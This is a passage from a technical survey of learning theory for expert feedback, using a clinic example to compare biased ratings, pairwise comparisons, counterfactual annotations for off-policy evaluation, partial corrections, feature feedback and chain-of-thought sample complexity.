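where V is the largest variance of a rating and h̄⁻¹ converts a rating back into a reward. The upper bound contains further factors for coverage and confidence and requires the learner to know the distribution of the noise. The lower bound applies even if every combination of patient type and treatment is equally common in the data. For the squared scale, h̄⁻¹ is a square root, so the bounds shrink only like 1/n^(1/4). Halving the guaranteed loss then takes 16 times as many ratings, instead of four times as many with unbiased ratings.

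The upper bound holds in this example, but the lower bound is doubtful. Its proof requires that the gap between two ratings is never much larger than h̄ of the true gap, and squaring violates this condition. In the supposed worst case, one treatment is worth 0.5 and the other σ/n^(1/4) more, where σ is now the standard deviation of ε. With σ = 1 and 10,000 ratings, the true rewards are 0.5 and 0.6. The average ratings are 0.25 and 0.36, and the standard error of their difference is about 0.01, so a learner would almost never confuse the two treatments.

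Another theorem covers data in which only the best treatment appears often. If only the variance of the noise is known, the pessimistic method can lose a fixed share of the maximum reward, however many ratings it has, because some kinds of noise produce more extreme values than the penalty allows for. Among 1,000 normal errors, the largest is typically about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean. Among 1,000 errors of the form ε|ε|, where ε is normal, it is about 6. In the proof, the number of treatments is the square of the number of ratings, so many treatments have a single rating, and at least one of those ratings is likely to be far too high. A clinic with ten treatments doesn't face this problem. A larger penalty can also avoid it if the shape of the noise is known.

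### Equally biased comparisons

For comparisons that follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly, Ji and colleagues adapt the pessimistic method of Zhu and colleagues and obtain a loss that shrinks as 1/√n. As published, the bound is useless for the clinic, because a table of 1,000 rewards introduces a factor larger than e^√1000, or about 5 × 10^13. But the algorithm allows rewards to differ by at most 2. If the bound used this limit, as the argument in the previous section suggests, 1/γ² would be about 91.

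On paper, 1/√n is much better than the 1/n^(1/4) for ratings on the squared scale. But this compares biased ratings with unbiased comparisons. Ji and colleagues therefore also study an expert whose comparisons follow the distorted values h̄(r) instead of the true rewards. For two treatments and one type of patient, they calculate how many reports of each kind are sufficient to identify the better treatment. The ratings have simple additive noise with standard deviation σ, and the clinic collects equally many for each treatment. They find that

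ratings needed / comparisons needed < 0.25σ².

According to this result, ratings need fewer reports whenever σ is at most 2. But the proof uses different inequalities for ratings and comparisons. With Hoeffding's inequality for both, the ratio is σ² for small gaps, so the two methods need the same number of reports at σ = 1. The bias cancels in both calculations because it changes the gap equally for both kinds of report. Comparisons therefore have no provable advantage when they are as biased and noisy as ratings.

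Ji and colleagues infer that comparisons have worked well in practice because people make them with less bias and noise. Their theorem is consistent with this explanation but can't confirm it, since it contains no data about people. The 2014 crowdsourcing experiments by Shah, Parekh and colleagues, whose timings appear in the first section, provide some direct evidence about noise. In a variety of tasks, comparisons were less noisy per answer than scores, although each comparison typically carried less information. Shah and colleagues concluded that comparisons give better estimates when their noise is low enough.

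Differences in response time can shift the threshold slightly. The earlier estimates for their age-guessing task were about 6 seconds per comparison and 7 per score. At those speeds, ratings would save time in the two-treatment example only if σ were below about 0.93, rather than below 1.

### Fitting the same ratings in pairs

A developer can also collect ratings and train the learner on pairs of them. This changes the loss function but not the expert's reports, which take the same time and contain the same errors.

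The simplest version keeps only which of two ratings was higher. This discards the size of each difference, so in the earlier example with normal impressions it would raise the number of ratings needed from 9,600 to about 15,000. A better version keeps the difference itself. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies when this helps, in a setting where the expert rates several treatments for each patient. A *pointwise* loss penalises the squared error in each predicted rating, while the paper's *pairwise* loss penalises the squared error in each predicted difference between two ratings for the same patient.

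The pairwise loss helps when something affects all the ratings for a patient equally and the learner can't predict it. Suppose half the patients are severely ill, with a baseline rating of 0.2, and half are mildly ill, with a baseline of 0.7. Treatment 4 adds 0.1 for everyone, treatment 7 adds nothing, and the learner's model uses only the treatment. If three quarters of the ratings for severe patients concern treatment 4, and three quarters of those for mild patients concern treatment 7, treatment 4 averages 0.425 and treatment 7 averages 0.575. A pointwise learner picks treatment 7, however many ratings it gets. A pairwise learner compares ratings for the same patient, where treatment 4 scores 0.1 higher, so it picks treatment 4.

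Lee and colleagues allow the baseline to be any function of the patient and assume only that the learner's class contains the part of the reward that depends on the treatment. For N_x patients with N_a ratings each, so that N = N_x·N_a, they bound the squared error in the predicted differences for a finite class 𝓕. Without constants, the bounds are

pointwise: 2ε_aprx + ((F² + F·R_max)/N_x + σ²/N) · log(|𝓕|/δ)

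pairwise: (F²/N_x + (σ² + F·R_max)/N) · log(|𝓕|/δ).

F is the largest value any candidate function can take, and R_max is the largest possible rating. ε_aprx is the squared error that remains even with the best function in the class. It is about 0.05 in the example with severe and mild patients, and it never shrinks. The pairwise bound omits this term and divides F·R_max by the number of ratings instead of the number of patients, which helps if the baselines are much larger than the treatment effects.

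The pairwise loss isn't always better, because it ignores the level of the ratings, which can be informative. Suppose the clinic knows that a double dose brings exactly twice the benefit of a single dose, and only 1% of its ratings concern double doses. A pointwise learner can estimate the benefit from ratings of single doses and double it. A pairwise learner gets useful information only from patients with ratings for both doses, and needs at least about 100 times as many ratings for the same precision. But if patients also have different baselines, the pointwise estimate is biased. Lee and colleagues prove bounds for linear models that reflect this tradeoff, and neither method's bound is smaller in every case.

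They found the same pattern in simulations with 200 situations and eight ratings in each. Without baseline differences, the pointwise learner did better in every run, as long as the data contained some useful comparisons. When such comparisons were rare but the baselines varied more, the pairwise learner did better.

In a second experiment, Lee and colleagues trained linear scorers to choose among answers that a small language model had written to 1,000 prompts. Three existing reward models provided the ratings. With at least 64 rated answers per prompt, the pairwise loss led to better choices for all three reward models. With 512 answers, it reduced the shortfall from choosing a worse answer by 9.7%, 13.0% and 24.0%. Few human experts would rate 64 answers to the same question, so these results mainly apply when a program provides the ratings.

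## Counterfactual annotations of actions not taken

An expert who rates the treatment recorded in a patient's file can also add counterfactual annotations, her estimates of what the other treatments would have done. These matter most where the files have gaps. If the clinic has never given treatment 7 to patients with weak kidneys, a learner can't tell from the files how well it works for them, however many files there are.

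### One visit, ten numbers

In the previous section, the clinic needed 400,000 visits with one rating each to fill in the table of 1,000 benefits, when a rating's error had a standard deviation of 1. If the expert also annotates the nine treatments the patient didn't get, each visit provides ten numbers, and 40,000 visits are enough. The clinic still needs 400,000 numbers in total, of which 40,000 are recorded outcomes and 360,000 are the expert's annotations. At 7 seconds each, the time people took to score an age in the crowdsourcing experiments, the annotations would take 700 hours.

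The tenfold saving assumes that the doctors chose treatments at random. If they already gave the best treatment to half the patients of each type, the earlier bound is only 80,000 rated visits, and annotating everything halves that number.

In learning theory, a learner has *bandit feedback* when it sees the reward of one action and *full information* when it sees the rewards of all actions. For a learner that picks the treatments itself, the earlier figures were about 412,000 visits with bandit feedback and 92,000 with full information. They differ by a factor of order |A|/ln|A|, which is about 4 for ten treatments and 145 for 1,000. The factor is smaller than |A| because a learner that sees one reward at a time can stop trying treatments that look bad, which a learner working from old files can't do.

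All these figures treat an annotation as if it were a real outcome, correct on average and no noisier.

### Estimating the value of a new policy

Before the clinic adopts a new protocol, it will want to know how well patients would do under it. Estimating this from records of other doctors' choices is called *off-policy evaluation*. This is much easier than learning a policy, because the clinic has to judge only one policy instead of choosing among 10^100.

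*Importance sampling* does this by reweighting the files. Let π_b be the policy the doctors followed and π_e the one the clinic wants to evaluate. Each recorded outcome r counts with the weight

ρ = π_e(a|s)/π_b(a|s),

and the estimate is the average of ρr over all files. If the doctors gave treatment 7 to 10% of patients and the new protocol gives it to everyone, each outcome of treatment 7 counts ten times and the others count zero. The estimate is correct on average if the doctors sometimes gave every treatment that the new protocol uses, a condition called *common support*.

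The disadvantage is high variance. Suppose the doctors chose evenly among ten treatments, the new protocol names one treatment per patient type, and that treatment has an average benefit of 0.6 for every type. The variance of ρr is then 13.24, of which 10 comes from noise in the outcomes and 3.24 from chance variation in how many files match the protocol. The clinic needs about 5,300 files for a standard error of 0.05.

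If every file where the doctor chose a different treatment has an annotation for the protocol's treatment, each file provides one usable number with a variance of 1. The clinic then needs only 400 files and about 360 annotations, so annotations reduce both the labels and the visits needed to evaluate a single protocol. Annotations of other treatments don't affect the estimate, because the protocol never uses them.

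### Why extra records give the wrong answer

Tang and Wiens (2023), in *Counterfactual-Augmented Importance Sampling for Semi-Offline Policy Evaluation*, show with a small example that adding each annotation to the files as if it were another patient fails. In a clinical version of the example, half the patients have a mild illness and get a benefit of 1 from either of two drugs. The other half have a severe illness and get 0 from either, so every policy is worth 0.5.

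The clinic's doctors always give drug A. Its files contain one mild patient, who had a benefit of 1, and one severe patient, who had a benefit of 0. The expert annotates only the mild patient and correctly estimates that drug B would also have produced a benefit of 1. The clinic wants to evaluate a policy that gives B to mild patients and A to severe ones.

If the annotation becomes a third record, two of the three records concern mild patients. The doctors now appear to have given each drug to half of the mild patients, so the record of A gets weight 0 and the record of B gets weight 2. The estimate is

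(0 × 1 + 2 × 1 + 1 × 0)/3 = 2/3.

Collecting more files with the same pattern of annotations doesn't help, because mild patients would still make up two thirds of the records.

Tang and Wiens repair the estimate by letting each patient count once. The mild patient's outcome gets a share α of her weight and the annotation gets 1 − α. The apparent frequencies of the two drugs among mild patients are then α and 1 − α, and her contribution is

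α × (0/α) × 1 + (1 − α) × (1/(1 − α)) × 1 = 1.

The severe patient contributes 0, so the average is 0.5 for any α between 0 and 1. If the expert annotates every treatment and the shares are equal, the method simplifies to multiplying each treatment's outcome or annotation by the new policy's probability for that treatment and adding up the results for each patient.

Tang and Wiens also simulated two-action problems in which the actions differ in value. In one, importance sampling had a standard deviation of 1.6 per record without annotations and 0.7 with properly weighted ones. Weighted annotations therefore give the same precision with about a fifth as many records. Adding the annotations as extra records instead raised the standard deviation to 1.8 and made the estimate about 0.2 too high.

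### Conditions for an unbiased estimate

The weighted estimate is correct on average if the annotations are correct on average and if every treatment the new policy uses for a type of patient appears for that type, either as a given treatment or as an annotation. The second condition is weaker than common support, so the clinic can evaluate treatments its doctors never gave.

Noise in the annotations doesn't bias the estimate, but a systematic error does. With equal shares, an average error of ε in the annotations of treatment a shifts the estimated value of always giving a by (1 − π_b(a|s))ε. If the doctors gave the treatment to 10% of patients and the expert overestimates its outcome by 0.1 on average, the clinic's estimate is 0.09 too high, and more files won't correct this. If the doctors gave it to 60%, the estimate is 0.04 too high.

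Tang and Wiens prove that complete annotations with equal shares never increase the variance, provided that the annotations are correct on average and as noisy as real outcomes. If the expert annotates some patients and skips others, the variance can be higher than with no annotations. To avoid this, they suggest training a model on the available annotations and using its predictions to fill in the missing ones.

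### Annotating a long course of treatment

In the long clinic, ordinary importance sampling multiplies the weights of all 20 decisions. If doctors choose evenly among ten treatments and the new protocol prescribes one at each visit, only one patient in 10^20 receives the protocol's treatments throughout, and all other files get zero weight.

The method of Tang and Wiens goes through each file from the first decision to the last. As long as the doctor gave the protocol's treatment, the method counts the recorded benefit and moves to the next decision. At the first decision where the doctor gave a different treatment, an annotation replaces the rest of the file, because nobody observed what would have happened under the protocol's treatment. The annotation must therefore estimate the total benefit of all remaining decisions. An expert who estimated only the immediate benefit would leave out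 the benefit of up to 19 later visits.

The annotation also has to assume that the new protocol makes all later decisions. AggreVaTe's values instead assume that the expert takes over, which is why the intensive regimen gets 19 points under AggreVaTe rather than 5. Each new protocol therefore needs its own annotations, which Tang and Wiens acknowledge may be difficult or impossible to obtain from clinicians.

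The estimate relies less on such judgements the more often the doctors already follow the protocol. If they choose at random, they depart from it at the first visit in 90% of files, so the expert has to imagine an entire course of treatment. If they follow it 90% of the time, 12% of files need no annotation, and the doctors follow the protocol for an average of about eight decisions per file before departing from it.

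Tang and Wiens tested the method on a simulator of patients with sepsis, with rewards between −1 and 1. They used 50 datasets of 1,000 patients each, in which the simulated doctors followed the best policy but occasionally chose actions at random. The table shows the typical error in a policy's estimated value, and how often the estimate correctly indicated whether the policy was better or worse than the doctors' own.

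| Annotations | Error | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.113 | 76.5% |
| Added as extra episodes | 0.128 | 50.0% |
| Weighted, assuming the new policy continues | 0.013 | 95.7% |
| Weighted, assuming the doctors continue | 0.070 | 86.8% |
| The same, corrected with a model of the patients | 0.028 | 90.1% |

Even annotations that assumed the wrong follow-up were better than none, and a model built from the files removed much of their error. But a program calculated all the annotations from the simulator, so the experiment did not test how accurately doctors could supply them.

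### Annotations inside a doubly robust estimate

Instead of reweighting outcomes, the clinic can train a reward model R̂ on its files and average the model's predictions for the new policy. This *direct method* has a low variance, but any systematic error in the model carries over to the estimate. *Doubly robust* evaluation starts with the prediction and uses importance sampling to correct it. Each patient contributes

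R̂(s, π_e) + ρ(r − R̂(s, a)),

where R̂(s, π_e) is the predicted benefit under the new policy.

Suppose the new policy's treatment is worth 0.6, the reward model predicts 0.7, and the doctors gave the treatment to 10% of patients. The correction averages 10 × (0.6 − 0.7) = −1 for those patients and is zero for all others, so the overall average is −0.1 and the estimate falls from 0.7 to 0.6. If the doctors had given the treatment to only 8% of patients while the clinic assumed 10%, the estimate would be 0.62, whereas importance sampling alone would give 0.48. The estimate is correct on average if either the reward model or the assumed probabilities are correct.

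*CANDOR* (Mandyam, Tang and colleagues, 2024) compares three ways to use annotations in this formula. The clinic can use them to train the reward model, to calculate the correction with the shared weights of Tang and Wiens, or for both. All three estimates are unbiased if the annotations are correct on average. If the annotations are biased, only the estimate that uses them only to train the reward model stays unbiased, because real outcomes correct the model's errors. The other two have the same bias as Tang and Wiens's estimate. With complete annotations and equal shares, both equal that estimate, because the model's predictions cancel out.

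But this protection requires many files when outcomes are noisy, because the correction still depends on the few patients who received the right treatment. For the earlier example with ten treatments chosen evenly, the next table shows how many files the clinic needs for a standard error of 0.05, and how far off the estimate is if the annotations are 0.1 too high on average.

| Use of annotations | Files needed | Error from biased annotations |
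|---|---|---|
| None (importance sampling) | 5,300 | none |
| In the reward model only | at least 4,000 | none |
| With shared weights, as in Tang and Wiens | 400 | 0.09 |

Even a perfect reward model can't remove the variance that comes from noise in the outcomes; it removes only the rest. If outcomes had a standard deviation of 0.1 instead of 1, a perfect model would reduce the number of files from about 1,300 to 40.

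The protection also requires common support and known probabilities for the doctors' choices. It doesn't cover a drug that the clinic has never prescribed, although Mandyam and colleagues give this case as a reason to collect annotations. For such a drug, no real outcome can correct the model, so the estimate relies entirely on the expert's judgement.

In the simulations, adding noise to the annotations barely changed any method's error. Bias steadily increased the error of methods that used annotations in the correction, but the version that used them only in the reward model remained fairly stable, even when that model had only partial information about the patient's condition.

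They also tested the methods on hospital records of patients who received intravenous potassium. They used the records of patients without kidney disease to estimate how well the doses doctors give to kidney patients would work. OpenAI's language model o1 supplied the annotations by predicting potassium levels after doses the patients hadn't received. With 100 annotations, the reward-model version had the smallest error, and its accuracy levelled off as the number of annotations grew. The method of Tang and Wiens had the largest error, which suggests that o1's predictions were biased. The researchers had to estimate the doctors' probabilities in this test, so the proof of unbiasedness didn't strictly apply.

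### When another annotation increases the variance

Annotations used in the reward model don't bias the estimate, so their errors affect only its variance. In *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation*, Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues (2026) work out when one more annotation increases this variance. Their reward model predicts the plain average of all recorded outcomes and annotations for each combination of patient type and treatment.

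Suppose a combination has m recorded outcomes with variance σ² and n annotations with bias ε and variance σ_g². Ignoring effects on other treatments, its contribution to the variance of the final estimate is proportional to

φ(n) = (n²ε² + η(mσ² + nσ_g²))/(m + n)²,

where η is the share of patients of this type who received a different treatment. The first term comes from the annotations' bias and the second from noise. Comparing φ(1) with φ(0) shows that the first annotation doesn't increase the variance if

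ε² ≤ η(σ²(m + 1)/m − (σ_g² − σ²)).

The more real outcomes the clinic already has, the harder this condition is to meet. It can never hold for a biased annotation if σ_g² is more than about twice σ².

Even if the first annotation helps, later ones may not. Suppose doctors give a treatment to 10% of patients, and 20 of its outcomes are recorded. Outcomes and annotations both have a standard deviation of 0.5, and the expert's estimates are 0.2 too high. The variance is then lowest with three annotations. With eight or more, it is higher than with none, because the growing bias outweighs the reduction in noise.

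Noisy but unbiased annotations follow the opposite pattern. If their standard deviation is 1 instead of 0.5, the first ten make the estimate worse, and the clinic needs more than 40 to get a better estimate than it had without any, because the plain average gives a noisy guess as much weight as a real outcome. If the clinic knew the noise levels and weighted each number by its reliability, an unbiased annotation could never increase the variance.

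The table below summarises the four cases that Xiang and colleagues identify. Noise counts as low if σ_g² is below 2σ², and bias as low if ε² is below ησ_g²/(2m).

| Noise | Bias | Variance as annotations increase | Best number for this combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Falls | As many as possible |
| Low | High | Falls, then rises | A limited number |
| High | Low | Rises, then falls | A large batch or none |
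| High | High | Rises | None |

In a simulated clinic with 100 patient types and five treatments, they found all four patterns by adding annotations from four artificial sources.

### Spending an annotation budget

A clinic may be able to get annotations from a senior doctor, a junior doctor or a language model, which differ in price and in the errors they make. Xiang and colleagues look for the mix that minimises the variance for a given budget. The best source can differ between treatments, and two sources can be better than one if their biases are in opposite directions. If the doctor's estimates are 0.1 too high and the language model's are 0.1 too low, using equal numbers of each cancels the bias.

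The clinic can't decide which annotations to buy for each treatment separately. If the reward model overrates all treatments for a patient type equally, the importance-sampling correction largely removes the error, so the effect of an annotation depends on which ones the clinic buys for other treatments. The algorithm of Xiang and colleagues substitutes a simpler upper bound for the term that links the treatments, finds an allocation that lowers the bound, and repeats, with no step making the allocation worse.

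In the simulated clinic, the resulting mix reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% compared with no annotations. The reduction was 10.77% in a simulation built from real student records, where three language models predicted how quickly students would answer. Evaluating with about 26% more files would achieve the first reduction without annotations, so annotations are worth buying only if they cost less than those files.

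The optimisation contributed little. A simple rule that always buys the annotation with the largest immediate benefit achieved a reduction of 20.4% in the simulated clinic, so a clinic could use this rule instead with almost no loss. The rule works less well for sources whose annotations help only in large batches, because the first purchase then looks harmful.

A harder problem is finding out how biased and noisy each source is. When Xiang and colleagues estimated bias and noise from a pilot study, the reductions were 19.13% and 8.47%. But the pilot used 20 annotations per source for every combination of patient type and treatment. That comes to 40,000 annotations in the simulated clinic, while the final plan could include at most 1,000, one for each file used to train the reward model. The method is economical only if the clinic can reuse the pilot's results or estimate a source's bias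 and noise for many combinations at once.

### Labelling outcomes hidden in text

Sometimes even the outcome of the treatment given is unclear, because it appears only in written notes. In *Optimal Expert Annotation for Evaluating Sequential Decision Policies from Text Records*, Chae, Nwankwo and colleagues (2026) worked with an organisation that helps homeless people, using about 40,000 of its case notes. An expert who reads a note can record how far the client has progressed towards a housing application. These labels describe what happened, so they aren't counterfactual annotations, but they also help evaluate a new policy from old records.

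A language model can label all the notes cheaply but makes systematic mistakes. Experts found a major milestone in 4.6% of notes, while an untrained model found one in only about 1%. Chae and colleagues therefore use the model's labels for every note, have experts label a random selection, and correct the estimate using the differences between the two sets of labels. They weight each difference by the inverse of its note's chance of selection, which keeps the estimate correct on average.

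They prove that the chance of asking an expert to label a note should be proportional to the standard deviation of what the label would add to the estimate. This standard deviation is large when the model is unsure about the note and the new policy would often lead to such a situation. Suppose it is 0.4 for half the notes and 0.1 for the rest, and the budget covers half of all notes. The experts should then label 80% of the first group and 20% of the second. Labelling at random would require about 36% more labels for the same precision.

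In their data, the method needed 25% to 31% fewer expert labels than random selection to reach the same precision. On a public dataset of votes comparing language models' answers, it needed 37% to 48% fewer.

The same rule could help a clinic decide which untaken treatments to annotate, but its guarantee wouldn't hold there. The correction works because an expert's label of a recorded outcome counts as the truth. Her estimate of an outcome that never occurred may be biased, and the clinic has nothing to check it against.

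### Learning a policy from annotations

Tang and Wiens, Mandyam et al., Xiang et al., and Chae et al. give guarantees only for the estimated value of a given policy. None of their papers bounds the number of annotations a learner needs to find a good policy.

When annotations are correct on average, the evaluation results give a rough bound. The clinic needs about 400 fully annotated visits to estimate the value of one policy. By a standard argument, estimating all 10^100 policies accurately at once takes ln|Π|, or about 230, times as many visits. That is 92,000 visits, the same as the earlier full-information figure. The learner can then choose the policy with the highest estimate.

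Biased annotations do more harm in learning than in evaluation. Suppose the annotations of each combination have their own bias, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the true values of the ten treatments vary by the same amount. When the clinic evaluates a fixed protocol from annotations alone, the biases of 100 patient types mostly cancel, leaving an error of about 0.01. But a learner picks the treatment that looks best for each type, so it tends to pick ones the expert has overrated. If both the values and the biases are normally distributed, the learner loses about 0.045 per decision, which is nearly all that the clinic tolerates, and more visits don't reduce this loss.

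There is some experimental evidence that annotations speed up learning. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (Karalus and Lindner, 2021) extends TAMER, a method in which a person marks each action as good or bad and the learner chooses the action it expects her to like most. In the extended version, when she marks an action as bad, she can add that another action would have been better in the same state, or that the same action would have been right in a different state.

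In tests on balancing a pole, landing a spacecraft and finding a goal in a grid, naming a better action made learning faster, mostly in the early stages. Later the learner made fewer mistakes, so it received fewer of these additions. Describing a different state helped less, and in some tasks it didn't improve on plain TAMER. Naming a better action still helped when a quarter of the feedback was random.

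The early advantage fits the clinic example. If only one of ten treatments is acceptable, a negative mark rules out one treatment, while a negative mark that also names the right treatment identifies the acceptable one immediately. Such a report is almost the same as a best-action report. It also takes more effort than a simple mark, but Karalus and Lindner didn't measure that effort because a trained program gave all the feedback.

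They also checked whether the learner was benefiting only from extra data. Correct feedback about unrelated states and actions helped less than the counterfactual feedback. But the counterfactual version also had a training objective that pushed the good and bad examples apart, which they switched off for the unrelated examples. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the annotations and how much came from the objective.

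## Corrections, explanations and worked reasoning

In Karalus and Lindner's extension of TAMER, the trainer judged one action at a time and, after marking it as bad, could name a better one. A doctor who reviews the learner's treatments for 20 patients at once can save work by accepting the whole list, or by correcting one mistake and leaving any others alone.

### Correcting one mistake at a time

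Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, study this kind of report for answers with c parts. In one of their examples, a biologist checks part of a proposed family tree and points out that dolphins and whales belong together, apart from zebras. In the clinic, each round goes as follows:

1. The learner picks a policy that agrees with all the feedback so far.
2. It applies this policy to a randomly drawn list of c patients.
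3. If every treatment is right, the expert accepts the list, which confirms all c treatments.
4. Otherwise, she picks one wrong treatment and replaces it with the right one.

In the first section, a correction only had to improve on the learner's choice. Here the replacement has to be correct.

The number of rounds depends heavily on which mistakes the expert chooses to correct. Suppose each patient has a severity score between 0 and 1, and a drug helps everyone above some threshold. The true threshold is 0, so everyone should get the drug, but the learner starts with a threshold of 1 and gives it to nobody. Each time the expert corrects its decision for a patient, the learner lowers its threshold to that patient's score.

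If the expert sees 20 random patients and corrects the mildest case, the threshold drops from 1 to about 0.05 on average, because every sicker patient must need the drug too. If she corrects the sickest case, it drops only to about 0.95. A label for one randomly chosen patient would lower it to 0.5 on average. Correcting the sickest patient gives the learner the least information, even though it is a natural choice because that mistake is the worst.

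Once the threshold is close to 0, few lists contain more than one mistake, so the expert rarely has a choice of which one to correct. Because she checks 20 patients for a rare error, each list lowers the threshold about 20 times as much as one random label would.

If the same list keeps coming back, a poor choice of corrections can slow learning for much longer. Suppose the 20 patients always have the scores 0.05, 0.10, ..., 1, and the expert always corrects the sickest patient without the drug. The learner needs ten rounds to get half the list right, compared with about two if the expert labelled patients at random. In general, the expert's choices can speed up learning by a factor of up to c or slow it by a factor of order c.

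Dasgupta and Luby prove that the delay can't be much worse than this, even if the expert deliberately picks the least useful corrections. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner finds a policy that makes no mistake on a share 1 − ε of lists within on the order of

(c/ε) · log(|Π|/δ)

rounds. After a similar number of rounds, every policy that agrees with the feedback gets at most a share ε of individual treatments wrong. The expert can't avoid a particular mistake forever, because each correction leaves her with fewer others to choose from. On a repeated list, a mistake can escape correction at most c − 1 times.

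For lists of 20 patients in the one-decision clinic, the second guarantee gives 92,000 rounds, with the constant set to one and δ left out. A similar calculation for random labels gives about 4,600. If the patients on each list are independent, a policy that errs on 5% of patients makes at least one mistake on 64% of lists. The first guarantee can then use an ε of 0.64, which lowers the number of rounds needed from 92,000 to about 7,200.

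The factor c is sometimes necessary for a learner that may pick any policy consistent with the feedback. Dasgupta and Luby prove this with examples where the learner keeps picking one of the worst consistent policies, so a learner that chose more carefully might need fewer rounds. They also show that the learner can keep each policy for a fixed number of rounds, instead of changing it after every correction, and use at most 4c policies in total, or 80 for lists of 20.

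All these results assume that Π contains the correct policy and that the expert never makes a mistake. She must notice any error on the list, because the learner treats an accepted list as 20 correct labels. Her report is easy for the learner to interpret because it contains only a patient and a treatment.

### Naming the feature that matters

The expert can also explain how a new patient differs from an earlier one. Suppose the learner recommends treatment 4 and points to an earlier patient who did well on it. The expert replies that the new patient needs treatment 7 and names a feature that separates the two cases, such as weak kidneys. *Improved Robust Algorithms for Learning with Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2022) traces the formal version of this setting to a 2018 paper by Dasgupta and colleagues.

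The named feature helps by limiting how many mistakes the learner can make. Suppose the patients fall into m groups, each with one right treatment, and a single feature separates any two groups with different treatments. The learner keeps one example patient for each group it has met, with a list of features that rule out the example's treatment. When it wrongly matches a new patient to an example, it adds the feature the expert names to that example's list. It never again matches a patient from the new patient's group to that example, so it makes at most m(m − 1) such mistakes, one for each ordered pair of groups. It may also make one mistake per group when it has no suitable example, for a total of at most m².

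With ten groups, the learner makes at most 100 mistakes, whether a patient's file contains 50 features or 50,000. A learner told only the right treatments would have to work out which features matter.

The argument requires a feature that separates the whole groups, not just the two patients under discussion. If some patients who need treatment 4 also have weak kidneys, the learner will wrongly exclude them. Dasgupta and Sabato, in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback* (2020), show that learning is still possible with an imperfect annotator, and that the number of mistakes doesn't depend on the number of features. The learner must also be able to check the named feature in every patient's file. It can't use an expert's report that a patient "looks unwell" unless the file records this.

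### Showing every step or only the answer

An expert can go further and write down every step that leads to her answer. Developers train language models on such worked solutions, known as *chains of thought*. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) studies a learner who must find a rule that reads the question and everything written so far and returns the next token. The expert applies this rule H times, and the last token is her answer. For each question, she reports either all H tokens or only the last one.

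In the terms used earlier, the next-token rule is a deterministic policy and the text so far is the state, so a worked solution is a demonstration. For a finite class, Joshi and colleagues prove that

(2/ε) · (log|Π| + log(1/δ))

examples are enough to answer all but a share ε of questions correctly, and this holds for both kinds of report.

The two kinds of report require different numbers of examples when the bound uses the *VC dimension* d instead of the size of the class. For rules that answer yes or no, d is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible combination of answers. A learner that sees only the answers may need on the order of dH/ε examples, while (d log H)/ε are enough for a learner that sees every step, apart from a factor of log(1/ε).

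Suppose an unknown checklist contains one yes/no entry for each of 19 patient types. For every patient, the doctor writes out the whole checklist in 19 steps, then copies the entry for the patient's type at step 20. One worked solution reveals the whole checklist, while an answer alone reveals only one entry. If the next-token rule outputs "no" whenever the text so far contradicts the checklist, the class of such rules has VC dimension 1. The final answers for the 19 types can still be any combination of yes and no, so the class of final-answer rules has VC dimension 19.

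*Sample Complexity of Autoregressive Reasoning* (Hanneke, Mehalel and Moran, 2026) shows that when a learner sees only final answers, the number of examples it needs can grow with the reasoning length H at almost any rate between constant and linear, depending on the class. The paper also proves that if the learner sees every step, the number of examples needn't grow with H. But this bound contains a further factor, the dual VC dimension, which can be exponentially larger than d.

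*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (Altabaa, Lafferty and Montasser, 2026) removes this factor with a simple method. The learner draws several random samples, with replacement, from its worked solutions. For each sample, it finds a rule that reproduces every solution in that sample. It then answers a new question by choosing each token by a vote among the rules. When there are two possible tokens, this method needs on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε worked solutions, which is the best possible.

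Voting helps because a single rule fails if it makes a mistake at any of the H steps. A vote succeeds as long as most rules are right at each step, even if different rules are wrong at different steps. With δ = 0.05, the method trains 10 rules for 20 steps and 16 for 1,000 steps.

The next table compares the guarantees for d = 10 and a 5% error rate, setting constants to one and omitting factors of log(1/ε) and log(1/δ).

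| Expert shows | Order of the bound | 20 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the answer, in the worst case | dH/ε | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Every step, any rule that fits | d log H/ε | 600 | 1,400 |
| Every step, with voting | d/ε | 200 | 200 |

These figures count examples, not tokens. Two hundred worked solutions of 20 steps each contain 4,000 tokens, as many as the expert would write if she gave only answers. Worked solutions save her more time if she spends most of it reading the question, or if she has to work through the steps anyway.

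Worked solutions can also reduce the computation needed for learning. Joshi and colleagues show that if the learner can efficiently find a next-token rule that fits given examples, it can learn efficiently from worked solutions. It may not be able to learn efficiently from answers alone, because it would have to guess the missing steps.

The theorems assume that the expert's written steps follow exactly from one rule in the class. If she often skips a step or writes it differently, there may be no rule in the class that fits. The method of learning from many correct answers, described earlier, does allow such variation.

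### How much a worked solution is worth

For a finite class, the bound of Joshi and colleagues is the same with and without the steps, yet a single worked solution was enough for the checklist. Altabaa, Montasser and Lafferty (2025), in *CoT Information*, introduce a measure that captures this difference. For the expert's rule π* and a rival rule π, they define

I(π*, π) = −ln P(π gives the same steps and the same answer as π*),

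where the probability is over random questions. The *CoT information* I(ε) is the smallest value of I(π*, π) among all rivals that give a different final answer to more than a share ε of questions.

A rival with such an error rate fits one worked solution with probability at most e^(−I(ε)), and it fits n of them with probability at most e^(−n·I(ε)). Adding this up over all the rules in Π shows that

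(log|Π| + log(1/δ))/I(ε)

worked solutions are enough. With answers alone, the denominator is ε. I(ε) is never less than ε, so the steps can't hurt if some rule in the class produces both the steps and the answers. The ratio I(ε)/ε indicates how many answers one worked solution is worth.

In a simple example from the paper, the steps are further answers. Suppose each question in the one-decision clinic lists 20 independent patients. The expert's steps are the treatments for all 20, and her final answer is the treatment for the last one. A rival rule that is wrong for 5% of patients matches her whole list with probability 0.95^20, or about 0.36, so I(0.05) is at least −20 × ln 0.95, or about 1.03. With 10^100 possible rules and ignoring δ, about 224 worked lists are enough, compared with about 4,490 final answers. Each list is as informative as 20 answers because it contains 20 treatments.

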